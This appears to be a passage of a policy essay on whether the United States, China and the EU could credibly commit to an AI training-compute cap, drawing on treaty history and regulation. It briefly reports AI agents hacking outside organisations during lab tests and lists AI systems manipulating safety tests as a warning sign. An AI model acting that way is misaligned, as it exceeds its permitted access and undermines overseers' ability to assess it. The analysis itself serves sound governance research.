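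The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 is a closer precedent for an AI treaty. It requires its members to punish companies that bribe foreign officials and forbids them to let national economic interest influence enforcement. In February 2025 Trump paused new investigations under the American bribery statute for 180 days, arguing that enforcement was making American companies less competitive. The Justice Department resumed investigations in June under narrower guidelines. The United States stayed in the convention and kept the statute throughout. A president could use the same argument about competitiveness to pause enforcement of a training cap.

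These two pauses were public, but a government could also slow inspections or leave posts at the regulator unfilled without announcing it. B would then have to infer the policy from a lack of penalties, which is also what it would see if every company were complying.

Companies cannot fully rely on a pause in enforcement, however. The federal government usually has five years to seek penalties, so a later administration could pursue a developer for a training run it completed under a more lenient one. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for more than three weeks after Trump's order, and restored it only after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be penalized. A cautious developer might want similar assurances before spending billions of dollars on a forbidden run.

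### How the risk adds up

If the government has a 20 per cent chance of repudiating the treaty in each four-year term, the promise has about a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of lasting three terms. To raise that to 80 per cent, the risk of repudiation would have to fall to about 7 per cent a term.

This calculation treats all treaties as equally vulnerable, but B may not know at the start whether the treaty has deep support in A. If B gives equal odds to a robust treaty, with a 5 per cent risk in each term, and a fragile one, with a 35 per cent risk, the average risk in the first term is still 20 per cent. The chance of surviving three terms rises to about 0.57, however, because a treaty that survives the early terms is more likely to be robust.

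B can also grow more confident in the treaty the longer it lasts. If it survives three terms, the chance that it is robust rises from 50 to 76 per cent, and its chance of surviving a fourth is about 88 per cent. Survival under a president who campaigned against it would be even stronger evidence. But this helps B only if it can bear the risk of complying during the early terms, when that risk is highest.

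### Do Senate treaties last longer?

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), Nyarko tested whether Senate treaties last longer than congressional-executive agreements, using data on 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, and counted an agreement as over when it disappeared from the State Department's annual list of treaties in force. Senate treaties were less likely to disappear in any given year, even after adjusting for the president, the subject, the partner country and whether one party controlled the government.

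Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many of these agreements ended because the parties had planned it. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on farm exports, each replacing the last with new quantities and terms. Nyarko's method would count such planned replacements as failures, though the cooperation continued. In a sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, Koremenos found that executive agreements were much more likely than Senate treaties to have a fixed end date.

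The objection is serious because B cares about whether A leaves early, not whether an agreement ends on schedule. Broad support may also explain both why a president sends an agreement to the Senate and why the agreement lasts. If so, B should be reassured when 67 senators vote for a cap, but it would gain little by insisting on the treaty form if those votes came from one party and a few reluctant allies.

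The legal scholar Oona Hathaway, whom Nyarko cites, expects presidents to find it harder to withdraw unilaterally from an agreement approved by both houses of Congress than from a Senate treaty. Others doubt this because a president could use an exit provision in either case, and about 70 per cent of the agreements in a sample that Koremenos studied have one.

### Are democracies more reliable?

Political scientists have also asked whether elections make a country's promises less dependable. Early research mostly suggested that democracies were more dependable. Brett Ashley Leeds argued in 1999 that leaders who answer to voters face worse consequences for abandoning an agreement. A year later, Lisa Martin argued that involving a legislature makes promises more credible because negotiators learn in advance what legislators will carry out.

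Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, replied that researchers had drawn the wrong conclusion from how long democratic alliances last. Democracies may have the greatest need for formal alliances, because changes of government and well-organised interest groups weaken their informal promises. When Gartzke and Gleditsch measured whether allies intervened in wars, they found that democracies were less reliable.

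In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) tested whether bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001 were more likely to end before their scheduled dates when a new leader drew support from different parts of society than the previous leader had. Such a change was associated with ending alliances early in nondemocracies, but had no effect on the probability in democracies.

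Researchers have since disagreed about whether democracies are more reliable allies. Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, found that democracies were no more reliable once their model accounted for how states develop. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, attribute reliability to geopolitical circumstances and opportunities to break promises. Chiba and colleagues estimate that allies honoured about two-thirds of the alliances tested by war over 200 years, but a smaller share after 1945. That decline comes from a few closely related cases. In *Measuring alliance reliability*, Norway's defence research institute, FFI, warns that the samples are small and skewed because they leave out alliances that prevented a war.

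B could learn little about rules on companies even from a clear answer. A government honours an alliance mainly by giving orders to its own armed forces, and may never have to do so. Under a training cap, it would have to restrain some of its richest companies every day, and those companies could lobby each new government for relief.

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found that democracies were steadier than nondemocracies on alliances, United Nations votes and economic sanctions. In trade, however, a new leader with different supporters made a change of policy more likely in both kinds of state. Trade is a better comparison for AI treaties than those other areas, because tariffs also create winners and losers among companies.

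Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found a more favourable result at the World Trade Organization, where a change of leader greatly increased the risk of a dispute in autocracies but not in democracies. The two findings are compatible because a government can change its trade policy considerably without provoking a formal dispute. B would be unwise to assume that democracy alone protects a cap from a change of government.

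### The American record

Four recent American reversals involved agreements and policies of very different legal strength.

| Commitment | Legal form | Support in Congress at the start | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention, 1992 | Senate treaty | Unanimous in the Senate | Trump announced withdrawal in January 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment, not legally binding | Majorities in both houses opposed it | Trump left in May 2018 |
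| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | Executive agreement | No vote | Trump left twice, and Biden rejoined in between |
| Biden's order on AI, 2023 | Executive order | No vote | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

The Iran deal lifted sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. International inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to those limits when Trump withdrew the United States from the deal. Iran began to exceed them about a year later. The deal's weak legal form made it easy to leave, but Obama had little choice. With 58 senators opposed, the deal would never have won the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs. That lack of support was also a large part of why the United States left.

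Biden's AI order was even easier to undo, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. Trump did so on his first day back in office, as his party's platform had promised. Chatham House notes that the order had imposed few binding constraints on developers, so no company had rearranged its business around it. Its revocation is therefore a poor test of whether a president would abandon a demanding rule that companies had spent years obeying.

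US presidents have repeatedly reversed the country's position on the Paris Agreement. Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed it until 4 November 2020. Biden brought the United States back on 19 February 2021, and Trump ordered a second exit on his first day back in office in 2025. The first absence lasted 107 days. That is a short interruption for a climate agreement, and a country can try to make up for it with deeper cuts later. If a treaty capped AI training instead, a developer could complete a 100-day run during an absence of that length, and the model would still exist after the country rejoined.

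The climate convention is the best evidence that a strong legal form cannot prevent an exit. On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), that listed 66 bodies and agreements, including the convention, which no other country has ever left. About half of those listed had links to the United Nations (Ahmed, 2026). Congress did nothing to stop the withdrawal. According to an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, the United States still has some duties to fund United Nations bodies, but it is far behind on its dues and may not pay.

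Even so, the United States had stayed in the convention for more than 30 years, while the Iran deal lasted less than three and the AI order less than 15 months. Senate approval may have helped, but the convention also set no binding limit on American emissions, so presidents who disliked climate policy could tolerate it. A training cap would cost developers much more and give its opponents a stronger reason to withdraw.

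Returning to a treaty can be easier than joining it for the first time. Nevitt and Patel argue that the Senate's 1992 vote still stands, which would let a new president rejoin both the convention and Paris within 120 days of taking office in 2029. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we'll always have Paris*, from a free-market advocacy group, presents leaving the convention as a way to keep a later president out of Paris. If Nevitt and Patel are right, leaving would only partly achieve that. After an American exit from an AI treaty, B would likewise not know whether the next president would rejoin, and it would have to decide whether to wait or resume its own large runs.

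### Reversals without an election

Policies can also change while the same president is in office. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its H20 chip to China, which effectively stopped the sales. In July it said it would grant the licences. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. No court ruling or vote in Congress forced any of these changes. The controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 ended even sooner. If a promise depends on one president's judgement, a risk figure for each four-year term can therefore understate the risk that the promise will be broken between elections.

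Control of Congress changes more often than the presidency. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, while Trump remains president until January 2029. The new majorities will be able to hold hearings and demand documents about how the administration deals with AI companies. But they will need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses, to enact a law, and they cannot make officials enforce it vigorously.

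A binding cap in those two years would need Trump and many members of both parties to agree, which is unlikely. If they did agree, the treaty would have supporters in both parties when the next president took office, and neither party could easily campaign against it as the other's mistake. Trump could make a sole executive agreement without Congress, but a successor could end it little more than two years later.

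### Why B might want an exit clause

An exit clause gives a government that is determined to leave a treaty a lawful way to do so, and it gives the treaty partner advance warning. A partner wary of withdrawal might still prefer a treaty that nobody can leave, and international law offers some support for this. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies it. But a government determined to escape such a treaty could break it openly or quietly stop enforcing it.

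A right to withdraw can also persuade a hesitant state to join. Suppose A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a cap will gain it 5 points and a 30 per cent chance that new discoveries will make the cap lose it 20. Without an exit, A expects 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5 points and refuses to sign. If it could leave after a year's notice and limit the loss to 4 points, it would expect 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 2.3 points and would sign. B would then get a treaty with a 30 per cent chance of ending early instead of no treaty.

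Koremenos describes how a fixed term made this kind of bargain possible in the coffee trade. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 raised and stabilised prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. Both sides could accept the first quotas because the limited term meant they would negotiate again. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in 1962 to 30.8 per cent in 1983, and the cooperation continued. Koremenos also doubts that the United States would have joined an indefinite agreement, since its aim was to protect Latin American economies during the Cold War.

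A training cap resembles coffee quotas because the number of operations needed for a dangerous capability may change quickly. States might accept a strict limit for five years but only a loose one permanently. But a fixed-term treaty ends if the parties do nothing. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, two days before it was due to expire. An AI treaty that needed renewal just after an American election could lapse because a new administration had not yet decided what it wanted.

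The length of the notice period matters too. Developers in A would still be under the cap during that period, but they could buy chips and prepare to start a large run on the day it ended, and B's developers could do the same. Twelve months' notice would help B more than three if it needed time to catch up, though a state with far more chips would keep its advantage however long the notice was.

### Would companies defend the rules?

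Companies sometimes oppose repeal because they have already paid to comply. American power companies spent more than $18 billion to meet limits on mercury pollution. They asked the first Trump administration to keep the limits, and in 2020 it did, although it withdrew the legal finding behind them. Manufacturers of refrigerants and air conditioners had invested in replacements for HFCs, gases that warm the climate. They lobbied for a law to phase HFCs down, and Trump signed one in December 2020, the month after the United States left the Paris Agreement. Two years later the Senate approved a matching amendment to the Montreal Protocol by 69 votes to 27.

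Corporate support for an agreement does not always keep a government in it. Large American companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly urged Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement in 2017, but he announced that the United States would withdraw. Boeing had agreed to sell Iranian airlines planes with a list price of about $20 billion, and lost the sales when Trump left the Iran nuclear deal.

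The comparison with power companies fits some AI rules better than others. A developer that had spent money on auditors, security for its model weights and a reporting system could not recover it after repeal, and might want to keep the rules so that new competitors had to pay as well. Complying with a training cap, however, mostly means not starting runs above the cap. The developer would still own its chips, and after repeal it could use them for the run it had been waiting to start.

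Developers that were behind would have more reason to defend the cap, because it would stop the leader from pulling further ahead while they caught up. As the gap closed, more companies would be close to the limit, and support for the cap could gradually shrink.

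## Whether China or the European Union could promise more convincingly

A divided Senate, a lawsuit or an election could each undo an American promise to cap training runs. China's leaders face none of these obstacles in the same form, so they are often thought able to bind their companies more credibly. That power would not be enough to reassure a treaty partner, because the government could also use it to order a developer to carry out a training run in secret.

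### When power weakens a promise

The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England's 17th-century kings struggled to borrow because nobody could make them repay. The revolution of 1688 gave Parliament much more control over public money, and by 1697 the government's debt had grown from about £1 million to nearly £17 million. Lenders trusted the crown more once it had less power, and they also had allies in Parliament. B has no allies in A's legislature, so limits on A's government help B only if someone in A wants to enforce them, such as a rival developer or an opposition party.

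The Soviet Union used a supposedly civilian organisation to break the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. Tens of thousands of people worked on its germ weapons programme, many of them for Biopreparat, which the government presented as a pharmaceutical enterprise. No Soviet newspaper or court could have exposed the programme, and Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

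Open societies can be slow to expose secrets too. The New York Times revealed the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, four years after it began.

The invented figures below compare a state that controls its companies tightly with one that controls them loosely but has a free press and independent courts.

| | Tight control | Loose control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a company breaks the cap against orders | 5% | 20% |
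| Chance that the government orders a secret breach | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that B discovers a breach in time | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of a breach that B does not discover in time | 17.5% | 6% |

With the same payoffs as before (4 points if the promise holds, −1 for a breach discovered in time and −6 for any other breach), B expects about 1.9 points from a treaty with the tightly controlled state and 2.2 from a treaty with the other, even though the second state is more likely to break its promise. If inspectors raised the discovery rate in the tightly controlled state to 80 per cent, B's expected gain from that treaty would rise to 2.5 points, and tight control would become an advantage.

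### What Beijing can make companies do

China would have little trouble passing a law. Its legislature almost never rejects what the leadership proposes, and its courts cannot strike down a national statute. But the leadership may still sign a treaty without ratifying it. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998, and has ratified neither.

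China's existing rules give officials several ways to control developers. Since 2022, companies have had to register algorithms that could influence public opinion. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service with that potential have also needed a security assessment and a registration, and 346 services had registered by the end of March 2025. In July 2026 the government added rules on AI ethics, agents and humanlike AI, which Zhao describes in *China's new AI rules* as a shift from broad principles to detailed duties. But the 2023 rules do not cover a model that a company develops without offering it to the public, so a training cap would need a separate rule.

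Chinese officials can also influence companies without published rules. Many large companies have Communist Party committees. A state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and appointed one of its directors. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Such an order can take effect within days, but a treaty partner has no text to read and cannot tell whether officials have quietly withdrawn it.

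Beijing can reach even companies that have moved abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed in December to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 they prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it, and by August Manus was independent again, according to Rong (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. An American developer that moved its training to a state outside the treaty would probably be harder to bring back.

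### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

The fullest display of this power began in November 2020, when regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the previous month. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. That July, regulators removed the ride-hailing company Didi's app from Chinese app stores, days after its shares began trading in New York. The government also banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, and New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people.

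A government that can close most of an industry in a few months could surely stop a training run. But the same episode is also evidence that China enforces its rules irregularly. Alibaba's offence was making merchants sell only on its platform. The authority found it had been doing this since 2015, although China's competition law had been in force since 2008. Such enforcement comes in campaigns separated by long quiet periods, and companies learn to watch the leadership's mood as well as the statute. By April 2022, with the economy slowing, the leadership was promising to support the same companies. If a training cap became inconvenient, China might change course in a similar way, with no vote or court case to warn B.

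### Local protection

Central orders also depend on local governments to carry them out, and those governments want growth, investment and prestige. In the 2010s, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported air pollution and disabled monitors to protect local factories, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

Shandong and Hebei were also at the centre of a treaty breach by private companies. The Montreal Protocol had ended legal production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising for several years. Another team used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly around the two provinces. Beijing then closed illegal production sites, and emissions from the region soon returned to their earlier level.

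This case is fairly encouraging for B. The central government seems not to have ordered the breach, and it acted once outsiders had good evidence. But the breach had lasted for years by then. Outsiders found it only because the gas drifted over other countries, and a training run emits nothing comparable.

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would run into these problems in China. It would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and rely on independent national regulators that could shut down training runs and dissolve companies. China has few such regulators. It created a separate electricity regulator in 2003 but left price-setting to the state planning agency, and merged the regulator into another body ten years later. An AI regulator in the same position might under-report a training run if a ministry wanted the model.

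Local officials could delay inspections of a company they regarded as a regional champion, such as the speech-recognition company iFlytek in Anhui. A developer could use smuggled chips, or train several models below the limit and combine them after the audit. Weak internal oversight would make this easier. For example, the retailer Pinduoduo released a shopping app that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data, and nobody inside the company stopped it. Finally, China's leaders might lose interest in the treaty once the country could make enough advanced chips at home, because threats from foreign suppliers would then matter less.

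Some of these failures could happen anywhere, and American regulators also face political pressure. China's civil nuclear industry suggests a better design. There, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work with Chinese agencies that are technically competent but not independent. An AI treaty could likewise require China to have capable central inspectors and keep records that outsiders can check, rather than require independent regulators, which its political system does not allow.

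China might not welcome foreign inspectors in company offices, however. In August 2026 its justice ministry ruled that the EU had exceeded its jurisdiction in its cross-border inquiries into the Chinese retailer JD.com, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). Inspectors under an AI treaty would have China's consent, which the EU lacked in that case, but China would probably define it narrowly.

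### The purchases China did not make

In the Phase One trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy $502.4 billion of American goods and services over two years, $200 billion more than the $302.4 billion it would have bought at 2017 levels. The Wire China's *Bury the U.S.-China Trade Agreement* (2022) puts the actual purchases at $288.8 billion, or 57 per cent of the commitment. China therefore bought none of the extra $200 billion and fell nearly $14 billion short of the $302.4 billion baseline.

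The pandemic reduced trade and travel, but WITA's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, which reprints an analysis by the economist Chad Bown, calls the target unrealistic and also blames the tariffs of the preceding trade war. China had reached only 54 per cent of the pro-rated target by June 2020 and 59 per cent of the annual target by December. The extra purchases due in 2021 were over 60 per cent larger than those due in 2020, so China could not catch up.

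China did better on promises that officials could keep by changing rules than on its promised purchases, which depended on thousands of buyers and on demand. In October 2020 the US government reported that China had carried out at least 50 of the Phase One deal's 57 technical commitments on farm trade, such as accepting more American meat plants as suppliers. A training cap is closer to these technical commitments, because it would require a few companies not to do something. Phase One is therefore weak evidence that China would break a cap. But it shows that a one-party state can promise an economic result it cannot produce, and that American negotiators can accept such a promise.

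### The draft export controls on AI

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed banning exports of 14 technologies and restricting exports of 26 more, in AI, biomedicine and solar power (Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026)). Of the 40, 23 concern AI. All 40 would be added to an existing catalogue, available in English as CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

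Rong explains that the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Biden's reporting rule also used the 10²⁶ threshold, which could make it easier to agree on definitions in a treaty.

The controls apply to transfers abroad and would not limit training in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that they also exclude foreign customers' use of a model through an app, a website or a programming interface. A developer could therefore train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and sell access to it worldwide without an export licence.

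Companies helped shape the draft, which is some evidence that Chinese developers can influence what their government promises. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying it had listened fully to leading companies beforehand. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that some in the industry had warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad.

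The ministries also required exporters of the listed technologies to register at once, while the draft was still open for comment. Six days later, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). American agencies have rarely put a new rule into practice so quickly. But officials can hardly have examined either company's models for dangerous abilities in six days, so the registration may have been little more than a formality.

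### Models that nobody can recall

Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, and anyone with enough computing power can then copy and run the model. Anthropic was able to withdraw its restricted models in June because it had kept the weights private, but the Chinese government could not recall a published model. It could punish the developer and order Chinese websites to delete the files, but copies abroad would remain.

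The draft controls would do little to slow such releases. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that open-source releases would qualify for almost automatic licences, and that technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. According to Rong, the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would escape any real restriction, even though both models exceed 2 trillion parameters. Rong adds that Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is also that large, would not qualify for the exemption because Baidu has kept it closed.

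A Chinese promise about dangerous models would therefore have to take effect before release. The new registration step could become a real safety review if officials had time to examine the models and the authority to refuse registration.

Openness also helps with verification. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model learns from. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, the estimate counts only those in use. If a published model uses 50 billion parameters at a time and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, training took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Outsiders can check the parameter count from the weights, but they have to trust the developer on the token count. With a closed model, they usually have to trust the developer on both.

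### Why Beijing doubts Washington

Chinese officials and scholars tend to describe the United States as the unreliable partner. In *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, the trade scholar Cui dates the start of the autumn 2025 dispute to 29 September, when Washington extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Americans usually start with the sweeping controls that China announced ten days later. Each government could present its own measure as a response to the other's.

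The complaints continued in 2026. In August, after the United States placed new limits on Chinese electronics and on imports linked to forced labour, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of seriously violating the consensus between the two presidents. It announced five countermeasures, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a report by CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control centre. In October, weeks after Xi's state visit, Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. The ministry protested, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

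None of these American measures broke a treaty, and the consensus was loose enough for each side to interpret it differently. But Beijing can cite them alongside the American withdrawals from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement, which are harder to explain away. China has also changed course quickly. In November 2025 its commerce ministry (2025) suspended part of its export controls on the United States for about a year in a one-sentence notice. When China published its draft AI controls the following October, the former American trade negotiator Wendy Cutler saw them as a sign of how fragile the truce was (China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026)).

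China has also tried to build a reputation as a supporter of international AI rules. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters there. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes the organisation's aims as cooperation, global governance and the safe and fair development of AI, but mentions no limits on developers. Xie and Huang report that China would make it easier to export technology to other members for joint work. Hosting the organisation would make breaching an AI treaty more embarrassing for China, but only if the breach were discovered.

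### What the European Union can sign

The EU can make treaties in its own name, and they bind both its institutions and its 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, would normally negotiate an AI treaty. The Council, where national ministers sit, would authorise signature, usually by a majority of at least 15 states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The European Parliament would then have to consent.

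An agreement that also covers national powers needs the approval of each member state, so even a regional parliament can sometimes delay it. In 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of Belgium, held up the EU's trade agreement with Canada for weeks. Member states also remain responsible for their own national security, and the AI Act does not apply to military systems. The EU could therefore promise limits on commercial models much more easily than limits on its members' armed forces.

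Before the EU joins an agreement, a member state or an EU institution can ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement is compatible with the EU's founding treaties. In 2017 the court objected to a planned agreement with Canada on airline passengers' data, and the EU had to renegotiate it. A similar request about an AI treaty would settle much of the legal risk from lawsuits before the EU's treaty partner limited its own developers. American federal courts do not give advisory opinions of this kind.

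### How the AI Act reaches developers

The AI Act is a regulation, so it imposes duties on companies directly, without 27 national laws. It applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. If a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

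Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine its developer. B might find these powers useful even in a treaty with the United States, because they give a regulator that does not answer to the American president access to American companies' records. Confidentiality rules would limit what the Commission could pass on.

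The first serious use of these powers may come soon. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported that in October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about how their agents had hacked other organisations that summer. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission replied that it was still assessing the companies' answers.

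The Act exempts research, and both companies were running tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered such incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the Commission could do little about a dangerous training run until the developer put the model on sale, and the EU would need a new law to implement a training cap.

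European laws are hard to repeal because the Commission has to propose the change and both the Parliament and the Council have to agree, but the EU can still weaken them. In November 2025, after companies had complained about cost and missing technical standards, the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The proposal left the safety duties on the most powerful models on schedule. The EU also occasionally leaves treaties. In 2025 it withdrew from the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, after years of argument over climate policy.

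### A believable promise about other countries' companies

The EU might be the most dependable of the three, but it has the least to promise. France's Mistral is its best-known model developer, and no European company is among the leaders. A promise that nobody would exceed 10²⁷ operations on European soil would change little today.

A promise about the European market would be worth more. The EU could refuse to let anyone sell a model trained above the cap, and a developer that broke it would lose access to about 450 million people. Some might accept that. Meta withheld several new models from Europe in 2024, citing uncertainty over EU rules. Like American release controls, a sales ban would miss models that developers keep for their own research. Washington has threatened tariffs over European rules on American technology companies, so the Commission might hesitate to exclude an American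 developer.

Europe's strongest means of pressure is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. Stopping sales of these machines to a country that broke a treaty would hurt that country's developers within a few years. But the Dutch government issues the export licences, so B would want a promise from it as well as from the EU.

The table compares how each government's promise of a training cap would fare at the four stages between signature and lasting compliance.

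| Stage | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the law | Difficult, because it usually needs 60 senators | Easy once the leadership agrees, though it may sign and not ratify | Slow but feasible for commercial AI; military AI needs national consent |
| Surviving in court | Likely for a clear, neutral statute, after a delay | Almost certain, because courts cannot strike down national laws | Likely, and the Court of Justice can rule before the EU joins |
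| Making companies comply | Strong powers over known developers, but few staff and little information about training | Very strong when leaders care; local protection is common, and outsiders could miss a secret order | Wide powers but little practice, a research exemption and few leading developers at home |
| Lasting politically | Weak, because a new president can withdraw or stop enforcement | No elections, but leaders can reverse policy suddenly and have no clear rule for succession | Fairly strong, because repeal needs broad agreement, though delays are possible |

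## Ways to make the promise more believable

None of the three governments looks strong at all four stages, so a treaty would have to make up for each government's weak points. The first stage is the easiest to fix for the United States, because B can refuse to take on any duties until Congress acts.

### Passing both laws first

A treaty can state that it takes effect only once each side has confirmed that its implementing law is in force. American trade deals already work similarly. Congress let the president bring the 2020 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada into force only after he determined that both countries had taken the steps needed to comply from the first day. Such a condition in an AI treaty would prevent a repeat of the three-year delay over chemical weapons.

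If one state's law took effect before the other's, only its developers would be under the cap. Each legislature could avoid this by making its cap start on the day the other's does. The US Supreme Court has accepted conditional laws since 1813, when it upheld a ban on British imports that Congress had tied to a change in French policy on neutral shipping.

B could also ask for legal challenges to finish before the cap starts, as they did before the TikTok law took effect. But an American judge might dismiss a challenge as premature while it was unclear whether B would pass its own law. Companies would then sue after the treaty had taken effect, when an injunction could cause a breach.

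If a treaty can't take effect until each state passes the necessary laws, it may never take effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, still have not ratified it. AI development can also continue during the delay. If two legislatures took two years to pass their laws, a developer that tripled the size of its training runs every year would be doing runs nine times as large by the end.

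A law that a government rushes through to satisfy a treaty partner may not last either. In 2008 Peru issued about a hundred decrees, many to prepare for a trade agreement with the United States that took effect in February 2009. Some made it easier to develop land in the Amazon, and Indigenous groups protested. More than 30 people died in clashes near Bagua in June 2009, and Peru's congress repealed two of the decrees that month.

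### Starting with small steps

Schelling suggested that parties who distrust each other divide a large exchange into small ones, so that neither gains much by cheating on any single step. An AI treaty could first require reports of large training runs, then add inspections, then impose a loose cap and tighten it.

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could be a first step toward making the promise more believable. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes it as a way to flag AI incidents that threaten national security. Neither side gives up much by joining, so joining is weak evidence of how either would act under a cap.

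In the earlier numerical example, starting with a small step can make joining worthwhile for B. Suppose B would discover 40 per cent of breaches in time. B gains 4 points if A's promise holds and loses 4 on average if it fails. With a 0.47 chance that the promise holds, B expects to lose about 0.2 points by joining. Now suppose the first step puts only a quarter of the total at stake, and half of all failures show up during it. B's average loss from a failure drops to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 points, and B expects to gain about 0.6 points by joining.

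Dividing the treaty into steps helps B because it can stop after an early failure. The smaller stakes alone would not change B's decision, since the gains are divided too. A government that planned to cheat would behave well at first so that B continued, then cheat at the step that mattered most. Some failures also cannot show up early. For example, a regulator that collects every report on time may still be unable to make a developer cancel a training run.

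Another way to limit the initial burden is to write duties that apply only when danger approaches. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), by a former official who worked on the international rules against money laundering, proposes that the United States and China agree on when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. Specified kinds of development would slow or pause if warning signs appeared, such as AI systems doing much more AI research on their own, cleverer attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in chip use.

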